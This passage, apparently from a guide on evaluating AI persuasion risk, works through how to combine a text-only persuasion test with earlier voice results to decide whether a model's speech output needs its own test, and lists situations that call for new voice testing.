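For a model below the limit, the company needs to estimate how much speech could add. Suppose the limit is an average attitude change of 10 points, and the text test finds a change of 6, with a margin of error of 1. An earlier experiment found that the most persuasive available voice added 1 point to the effect of text, with a margin of 2. The combined estimate is 7 and its margin is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, so the plausible range ends at 9.2. That is below the limit, so the text test is enough. If the text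 test had found a change of 7, the range would have ended at 10.2 and the company should have tested the voice.

That calculation holds only if the earlier experiment is still relevant. A new voice test is necessary when a model gains control over its own tone, users can clone voices, or the system starts calling people who did not ask to hear from it. Material that is hard to follow by ear, like the difficult message in Chaiken's thesis, also needs its own test. A company should test its voice product aloud, in more than one voice, before describing it as low-risk.
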